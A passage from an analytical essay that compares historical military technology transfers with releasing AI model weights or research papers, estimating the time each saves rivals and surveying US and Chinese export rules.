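| Llama, 2023 | Model weights | Free download | Chinese models of similar size | Almost none for ChatBIT | Inferred | Yes, for open-weight models |
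| o1, 2024 | An announcement, paid access | Publication, sale | A training method and a base model | 0 to 10 months, perhaps 3 | Inferred | Down to months |

Apart from the East German figure, which is in years of growth, only three entries exceed four years. The Su-27 entry measures how much sooner China owned such a fighter, and buying a weapon is the easiest way to get it early. The estimate of time saved on the radar came from Soviet ministries that wanted more Western documents, and the estimate for chipmaking equipment came from American officials who wanted tighter controls. The chipmaking figure measures a fall in the Western lead, which also depends on how fast the West was advancing.

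### Sooner, better, or without help

A transfer can give a country a capability sooner, give it a better version on the date it would have had one anyway, or teach it to make the next version alone. People often use one number for all three effects. Sandys told the Commons that selling the Nene had cut Britain's lead by two years, and moments later said it had handed the Soviets two years' development work "on a plate" (Hansard, 1953). Those are different claims, because engineers spared two years' work may spend the time on a more ambitious engine.

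China's first Su-27s are the clearest example of a military getting something sooner. The F-18 documents probably improved Soviet fighters without getting them delivered any sooner. Soviet tanks are a more extreme case. In 1985 the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged Soviet tank technology to be about as good as the West's or slightly better, yet the armour and optics ministry saved more money by using Western technology than any other Soviet ministry. Its designers were improving an already strong product and had no gap to close, so measuring the benefit in years of catching up would miss it entirely.

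A country's ability to make the next version alone becomes clear only when outside help stops. Soviet physicists tested an atomic bomb of their own design two years after testing the copy. Shenyang had prototypes of the J-11B about three years after Russia cancelled its kits. The Pentagon officials of 1985, however, thought the Soviet Union as a whole still depended on the West for innovation, although it had reached an adequate level in nearly all important military technologies.

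The same deal can have very different effects in the short and long term, as the Su-27 deal did. In a war in the 1990s, only the imported aircraft would have mattered. Over several decades the trained industry matters more, because it keeps producing aircraft after the imports wear out.

### Four explanations

The Bucy report held that how much a transfer helps the recipient depends on its type, with teaching near the top and products sold alone near the bottom. The Su-27 case fits this best, because Shenyang learned from Russian technicians and went on to build other fighters. The Spey case fits worst, because Xi'an also received a licence and training but probably saved no time. Teaching seems to work only when the manufacturer has a customer who keeps ordering, which Shenyang had and Xi'an did not.

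The evidence for absorptive capacity is better, because the VPK's figures allow us to compare industries within one country. In 1976–80 the Soviet chemical industry received almost 4,000 pieces of Western hardware, more than any industry except electronics, but ranked only tenth in money saved. Aviation ranked sixth in hardware and second in savings. The savings figures cover only research costs, so they may leave out other benefits to chemical plants.

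Ufimtsev's theory fits this explanation best, since Lockheed had a pressing use for it and Soviet designers did not. ChatBIT fits it worst. The PLA's researchers were able to use Llama, but it saved them almost no time because they could soon have used Chinese models instead. A more capable recipient can make better use of a technology, but it would also have developed the technology sooner on its own. Countries should therefore save the most time when they are able to use a technology but are still some years from producing it.

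Countries can also be strong in one kind of capacity and weak in another. Pentagon officials thought Soviet research was stronger than Soviet manufacturing. In China in 2014, manufacturing was no longer an obstacle, but outside a few areas such as missiles, applied research was not yet good enough for modern weapons, according to *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. If both judgements were right, the Soviet Union should have gained more from machines and China more from designs.

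Complexity, the explanation that Gilli and Gilli favour, fits China's fighter engines best. Engines also have to be far more reliable than most weapons. The Gillis noted in The Diplomat that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter, whereas the early Sidewinder was well worth copying even though it failed about four times in ten. Complexity fits the B-29 worst, because copying the bomber probably saved more time than copying the Sidewinder, even though the bomber was vastly more complex. The time saved is the difference between how long engineers take to copy a design and how long they would have taken without it, and complexity lengthens both.

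Of these cases, Ryad is the one best explained by the originator's pace of development. IBM kept releasing new machines, and the Soviet lag stayed at six or seven years and then grew. The originator's pace is least useful for explaining the Nene case. British manufacturers were already abandoning engines of that type by May 1953, according to The Spectator (1953), yet a year later Soviet designers had powerful axial engines too. An originator's pace strongly affects whether a gap closes, but it has no direct effect on time saved, which is the difference between when the recipient gained a capability and when it would have gained it without the released technology.

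No single factor explains every case in the table, but several depended on whether the transfer supplied the part that would otherwise have arrived last. Before the Soviets got the Nene, they had captured German engines that fell short of what the MiG-15 needed, according to Smithsonian magazine, so a better engine made the fighter available sooner. Fuchs's drawings probably saved less time than their detail suggests, because the Soviets were still waiting for plutonium. The bearing grinders did little for missiles because bearings were not in short supply, and no aircraft was ready to use the Spey engine.

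### Why the record misleads

Two economic studies of espionage include the story of monks who smuggled the secret of silk out of China in the sixth century. In Glitz and Meyersson's version, the monks probably hid silkworm eggs in bamboo canes. People still tell the story because the theft worked, and if other monks tried and failed, nobody recorded it.

The other study, *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), is unusual because it includes failed thefts. It uses American court records, which contain both failed and successful thefts because prosecutors charge people for both. In one of the 164 incidents, the authorities arrested a technical director at an American paint company before he could deliver its secrets to a Japanese rival's office in Shanghai. China was the intended beneficiary in 80% of cases. The study found that Chinese exports rose even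 in industries where the thieves had failed, so anyone who looked only at the successful thefts would have credited espionage with growth that was happening anyway.

Some successes are also missing from the record, because the data cover only thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed. Kao and Tadepalli quote a security researcher who believed that most victims rarely notice, so the best-run operations may never be listed.

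Popular retellings also introduce errors. Smithsonian magazine reports that Attlee offered the Soviets a licence to build the Nene for civilian use only, but according to Hansard (1953), his government had refused to sell the manufacturing rights. With a licence, the case would have tested how much engineers can learn from being taught, rather than how much they can learn mainly from a finished engine.

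Many estimates come from people with something to gain. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, a 1984 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cited estimates presented to Congress that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union far more than $100 billion in military research and development. The magazine later recounted that the Reagan administration was then trying to win over a bureaucracy that had long dismissed Soviet economic espionage as unimportant. The VPK's own accounts put the research savings for 1980 at about 400 million roubles, which Pentagon officials converted to $640 million. At that rate, saving $100 billion would have taken more than 150 years. The VPK counted only part of what it obtained, but the uncounted part would have to be enormous to make up the difference.

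An estimate deserves more trust when people with opposite interests agree on it. Flerov, who wanted credit for Soviet physicists, said that spies had saved the Soviets one or two years at most. Gordon Dean ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, which guarded American bomb secrets, so he had reason to treat losing them as serious. In November 1950 he also said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. But Dean knew little about the Soviet project from the inside, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

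Even a disinterested historian has to guess when the recipient would have succeeded unaided. Suppose a country starts a project in 1942, obtains stolen drawings and succeeds in 1950. The historian judges that it would otherwise have succeeded in 1952:

time saved = 1952 − 1950 = two years

The drawings saved one year if the true unaided date was 1951, and three if it was 1953. A one-year error is only 10% of a ten-year project, but it is half of the two-year saving. Real errors are often bigger. Even Kurchatov missed his own first target for the Soviet bomb by two years, and an error of that size in the unaided date would wipe out the saving or double it.

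### Having a weapon and using it well

Most of the dates in these estimates mark when a country had a technology, which may be long before its forces could use it well. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is about that delay. He set it out in a 2010 book, reviewed in *The Diffusion of Military Power* in Strategic Studies Quarterly. In his view, how a military innovation spreads depends mainly on how much money it takes to adopt and how much the organisation has to change. Change is hardest when it threatens a force's sense of its purpose or the standing of the officers who run it.

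Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. The British navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals were devoted to battleships and saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them, as Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Japan and the United States, which had less invested in battleships, used carriers as mobile airfields and overtook Britain.

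The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and, by Horowitz's account, failed. Soviet military intelligence had obtained documents on a carrier's steam catapult for use on a new ship, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. But launching and recovering aircraft and working with the rest of a fleet take practised crews, which no document can supply. If a navy gets a catapult design two years early but needs ten years to train its crews either way, the design does not make it ready for war any sooner.

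Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require much less reorganisation, and even a crude one is enormously powerful. The Soviet military therefore probably got nearly the full benefit of whatever time Fuchs saved, once the Tu-4 could carry the bomb. The MiG-15 was also easy to adopt, since it was a faster aircraft for an air force that already flew fighters.

The theory's weak point is that organisational flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz also applied it to suicide bombing, which is cheap but demands a lot of an organisation. He argued that older groups such as the Provisional IRA were too set in their ways to adopt it, while al-Qaeda was not. In an exchange on the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Gilli and Gilli objected that he had judged a group's flexibility by its age, when size would be a better guide. Horowitz has conceded that arguments about military culture have a related problem,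 because it can be hard to tell whether a force can adopt a technology until it has tried.

Still, some differences in adoption are too large to be explained by how they are measured. In the mid-19th century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Horowitz, raises a similar possibility for AI. American companies could make the breakthroughs first, and China could get them later but put them to use faster than the US government.

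## Releasing model weights compared with releasing papers

Anyone with enough chips can use a model's weights immediately. A paper on how the developer trained the model is of much use only to organisations that can already train large models, but what they learn from it may help with every model they make afterwards.

### What weights contain

Like a captured B-29, a set of weights is a working product that reveals only part of how its makers built it. The files show the model's architecture, meaning the number of layers of calculation and the size of the tables of numbers in each. They don't show the training data, how the developers filtered it, which problems they used for reinforcement learning, or which experiments failed. Nobody knows how to reconstruct the full training process from the weights, and different processes can produce models that behave similarly. Researchers can sometimes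 recover training text by prompting the model, but only in fragments.

Copying the product is far easier than it was for Tupolev, and the copy is exact. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). If each one takes up a byte, a connection of one gigabit per second can download the whole model in an evening:

2.8 trillion bytes × 8 bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 22,400 seconds, or about six hours

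The recipient still needs computers to run the model. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many laboratories used for training in 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 would fill at least 35 H100s. Serving many users at once would take more. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Most air forces have the budget for that, unlike most militias.

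Armed forces also need engineers to connect the model to their own data and networks, and officers who know when to trust it. An article in Lawfare makes a similar point, comparing China's open models with its earlier exports of telecoms equipment. The weights cost the recipient almost nothing, but they are useless without the systems around them. Soviet programmers had the same problem with the Ryad computers, because they had IBM's programs but lacked its factories.

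A recipient can also alter the weights. Fine-tuning can adapt them to almost any application, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and ChatBIT's developers used it to teach Llama about military matters. It can also stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Because the model runs on the recipient's own computers, the recipient can use it with secret documents, and the original developer cannot monitor its use or switch it off. But fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already has, and it doesn't teach a military how to train a new model from scratch.

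### What a paper contains

A research paper shows that a method works and describes it well enough for skilled readers to work out the rest, but it doesn't provide a working model. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team spent two months filling the gaps in DeepSeek's paper, and could then reuse the method on any model they liked.

To use the recipe for an entire model, however, a reader has to be able to afford the training. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ operations, which is one of the thresholds in China's draft export rules. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice:

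10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 8,000 chip-years

A laboratory that wanted to finish in three months would need about 32,000 chips, roughly 900 times as many as it takes to hold Kimi K3. That figure excludes failed experiments. Few organisations have that many chips to spare.

Some papers are much cheaper to use, but often only because someone else has released weights, as with the Berkeley group's $30 experiment. Each kind of release therefore makes the other more useful. The weights let the reader skip the most expensive stage of training, and the paper explains what to do next.

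### Two recipients

To see who gains from each kind of release, suppose an American laboratory finishes a new model in month 0. Its strongest foreign rival publishes the weights of every model it makes and is eight months behind, about the lag that US government testers measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A third country's armed forces have 100 chips and a few dozen engineers, and use whichever open model is best. They are already building software around an older model and will finish in month 3. After that they can swap in a better model on the day it appears:

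date they can use the new model = the date they get the weights or the date their software is ready, whichever is later

If the American laboratory publishes nothing, the rival matches its model in month 8, and the armed forces download the rival's version. If it publishes only a detailed paper, the rival spends two months filling the gaps and three months training, so its version is ready in month 5.

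| | Nothing published | Weights published | Paper published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed forces can use a model this good | Month 8 | Month 3 | Month 5 |
| Rival laboratory has a model this good | Month 8 | Month 0 | Month 5 |
| Rival laboratory finishes its next model | Month 20 | Somewhat before month 20 | Month 17 |

Releasing the weights saves the armed forces five months. Releasing the paper saves them three, but only because the rival trains the model and gives it away. The armed forces would need 80 years to train it on their own 100 chips.

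The weights help the rival more at first, saving it eight months on this model, compared with three for the paper. The paper helps it more with the next model, because its engineers learn the method three months early and can move on. With only the weights, they could use and distil an excellent model but would still have to discover the method themselves. The least certain number in the table is how much time distillation would save them. If it is more than three months, the weights would help the rival more with both models.

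The result also depends on the other assumptions. If the armed forces need a year to finish their software, neither release saves them any time, because an equally good open model arrives in month 8 anyway. If the rival is three years behind instead of eight months, it gets this model 36 months early from the weights, or one as much as 31 months early from the paper, but it can learn how to make another only from the paper.

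A government that mainly fears what weak militaries might do in the next year or two should therefore worry more about weights than papers. If it fears losing its lead to a strong laboratory over a decade, it should worry at least as much about papers. For the United States, losing its lead is the larger concern, because the PLA can use the models of strong Chinese laboratories.

### Whether another release adds anything

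Good open models already exist, and the best are Chinese. The R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

This objection is correct for a model no better than the best open one. ChatBIT's developers could soon have used a Chinese model in place of Llama. US officials accepted the principle in January 2025, when they wrote a rule to control the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted any model less powerful than the most powerful open one.

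The objection is weaker for the best models. Most estimates put open models four to eight months behind closed ones, so releasing the weights of a leading model would make its capabilities available to everyone about that much sooner. R Street's own example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in other widely used software. By September, an open Chinese model had reportedly almost matched Mythos's preview version at building attacks. Even a five-month lead lets programmers repair many flaws if they learn of them before attackers do.

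Just Security concedes that export controls may gain time, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads when open releases spread innovation around the world. Both claims are plausible. Whether gaining a few months is worthwhile depends on what the leader does with them.

How much an American release helps foreign militaries also depends on whether China keeps releasing its own models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. If he is right, armed forces in other countries would have to wait longer for a good open model, so an American one would save them more time. The benefit to the PLA would not increase much, because it could presumably still get the Chinese models.

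### Allies, defenders and thieves

Open models also help a country's own forces and its allies. An industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), points out that the US military already relies on open-source software. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* notes that users can inspect, modify and run open models. An allied defence ministry could therefore run one on a classified network without relying on an American company's servers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that penalising them at home would let other countries take the lead in open models.

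These benefits may well outweigh the harm of a particular release, but the release still saves a rival just as much time. The benefits are also uneven. A browser maker can release a fix within days of finding a flaw, while a power company may run the same old software for years. Attackers with the same model would have much longer to use it against the power company.

Anthropic argues that what matters is whether authoritarian governments get powerful AI at all, and that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret and given only to the PLA. This is a fairly generous position for a company that sells access to closed models and competes with open ones. The argument is a good reason not to judge China's military AI by what Chinese companies publish, but it doesn't establish how much an American release would add to China's capabilities.

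A rival might also steal closed weights. If it could do so within weeks, keeping them secret would deprive allies and researchers of a useful model and barely hinder the rival. But theft is risky for the thief and often fails, as American court records on economic espionage show. A successful thief also has reason to keep the files to itself, so other countries don't benefit. Secrecy therefore protects weights better against weak militaries than against a state with first-rate hackers. A training recipe is harder to steal all at once because it is spread over code, data and the memories of many engineers, though engineers can take what they know to new jobs.

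### When AI does the research

Tacit knowledge protects a laboratory's lead only while rivals are slow to learn it. An AI model that can run experiments could help them learn it faster. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

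AI agents make papers more useful to readers who have plenty of chips, because the agents could try the likely missing settings in parallel, perhaps in a few weeks instead of two months. Leaving details out of a paper would therefore protect its authors for less time.

The value of weights changes even more if the model is good at AI research. Tupolev could measure every part of his captured B-29s, but the planes couldn't do design work for him. Releasing such a model would be closer to giving away keystone equipment, because recipients could use it to develop other models. In the worked example, the rival's next model might then arrive well before month 20, and the weights could be worth more than the paper even in the long run.

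Agents would still need chips to test their ideas, so the armed forces with 100 chips would make slow progress however good the model's advice was. The rival laboratory would gain most, which weakens the rule that releasing weights mainly helps weaker actors.

### American law

US export rules generally don't apply to "published" technology, which section 734.7(a) of the Export Administration Regulations defines as technology that anyone can obtain without restrictions on passing it on. Papers on public websites and openly released weights both qualify. The Commerce Department made the exemption for weights explicit in a January 2025 rule, reasoning that the economic and social benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong).

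According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule would have put weights that a foreign developer trained on American-controlled chips under US export controls unless the developer made them public. Foreign developers therefore had an incentive to release exactly the models that the United States wanted to control. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

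The department's main action on models in 2026 concerned closed ones. On 12 June it told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The legal basis was open to question, because a foreigner who uses a model over the internet never receives its weights. The department acted because of the models' hacking ability and had removed the controls by 9 July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

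Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai must have trained the model long before, so only the timing and the advertising could have been a response. But the episode gave foreign customers a reason to want weights of their own. On a panel that month, Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026).

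American law can therefore do little about weights that are already public. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating them. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious one, since anyone who downloads a model still needs them to run it. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be put into practice. Congress could forbid American companies from publishing more of them, but it could not recall existing copies or stop Chinese releases.

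A law requiring a licence before publication would also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Papers are plainly speech, and American courts very rarely let the government block speech in advance. In 1979, a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case some months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

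Whether weights are speech is less clear. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Nobody can read trillions of weights the way programmers read source code. Researchers do study weights, which gives publishers some argument for protection, but most people download weights to run them.

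If courts accept that distinction, the government will find it easier to restrict weights than papers. That would suit a government worried about weak militaries. It would be a problem for one that is losing its lead to a strong laboratory, because papers would be the most useful thing to withhold and they have the strongest constitutional protection.

Even without the First Amendment, the case for restricting papers would often be weak. One of the Corson panel's conditions for limits was that nobody else was releasing the information. Much AI research would not meet this condition, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their own methods. A company's unpublished methods might meet it, but the company already keeps those secret.

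### China's rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the commerce ministry's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, companies have to register before transferring a listed technology abroad.

A large model's core technology would need permission if the model met any one of three conditions, according to Rong (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*:

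- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 are over the second threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but ranks in the top ten. However, the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so of these four models it would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

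Future open releases would need a licence, but Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that it would be automatic. A commerce ministry spokesperson said companies could basically export as soon as they had filed. The ministry also excluded access through apps, websites and programming interfaces from the requirement, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US Commerce Department did almost the opposite in June, when it restricted the use of two closed models and left published weights alone.

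A model's training data could matter more than its size. The rules would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered by late October.

In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that month by the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Vivek Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in China's longtime embrace of open-weight models. The shift is only potential because an automatic licence doesn't stop anyone from publishing. But Chinese companies haven't needed a licence to release a model until now, and a ministry that issues licences automatically could later delay them.

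China has practical reasons to keep allowing open releases. Cheung and Wang argue that they help offset its shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Webster adds that companies with too few chips struggle to serve customers and train new models at the same time, and a customer who downloads the weights supplies his own chips. He wrote in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. Cheung and Wang saw it moving towards tiers, with basic models free to all, the most advanced ones subject to a security review, and the most sensitive confined to China. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers everywhere take a similar approach, basing a model's openness on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

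### What developers now withhold

Leading American companies have long kept their best weights and recipes secret, and they have begun to withhold evidence about their research too. When METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers.

Rivals could still read the conclusion. A laboratory that had doubted whether AI could speed up its research now has a good reason to try, though it doesn't know which tools or working methods produced the gain. The redactions also prevent outsiders from checking METR's estimate. Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, but a company could give the same explanation for hiding evidence that was merely embarrassing.

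Anthropic and OpenAI withheld more in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing the statement, and did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

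Even so, codebreakers in other countries learned that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them. They could also rule out the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, because the companies said these were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency narrowed the search further by confirming that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record (2026). So did the Financial Times, which reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit (2026).

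The most useful clue may be that two companies succeeded separately. One discovery might have been luck, but after two, a third laboratory with similar models can reasonably expect to find something too.

Complete silence would have had its own drawbacks. The companies wanted organisations to start replacing their encryption, and organisations need a reason to replace encryption that seems to work. Both companies also brought forward their own switch to the newer standards, to the first half of 2027. Outsiders might have noticed that and drawn conclusions, as Flerov did when American physics papers disappeared.

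An announcement mainly saves a rival the time it would have spent before deciding to try:

time saved by an announcement ≈ the date the rival would have started unprompted − the date it starts after the announcement

OpenAI's announcement of o1 probably saved DeepSeek little time in deciding what to pursue, because DeepSeek already had its own reinforcement learning method. Learning that AI can find weaknesses in encryption could save much more time for a government that had never thought of using its best models to look for them. The government would still have to find the weaknesses itself, but AI models are now so good at mathematics that this may take less time than deciding to look.
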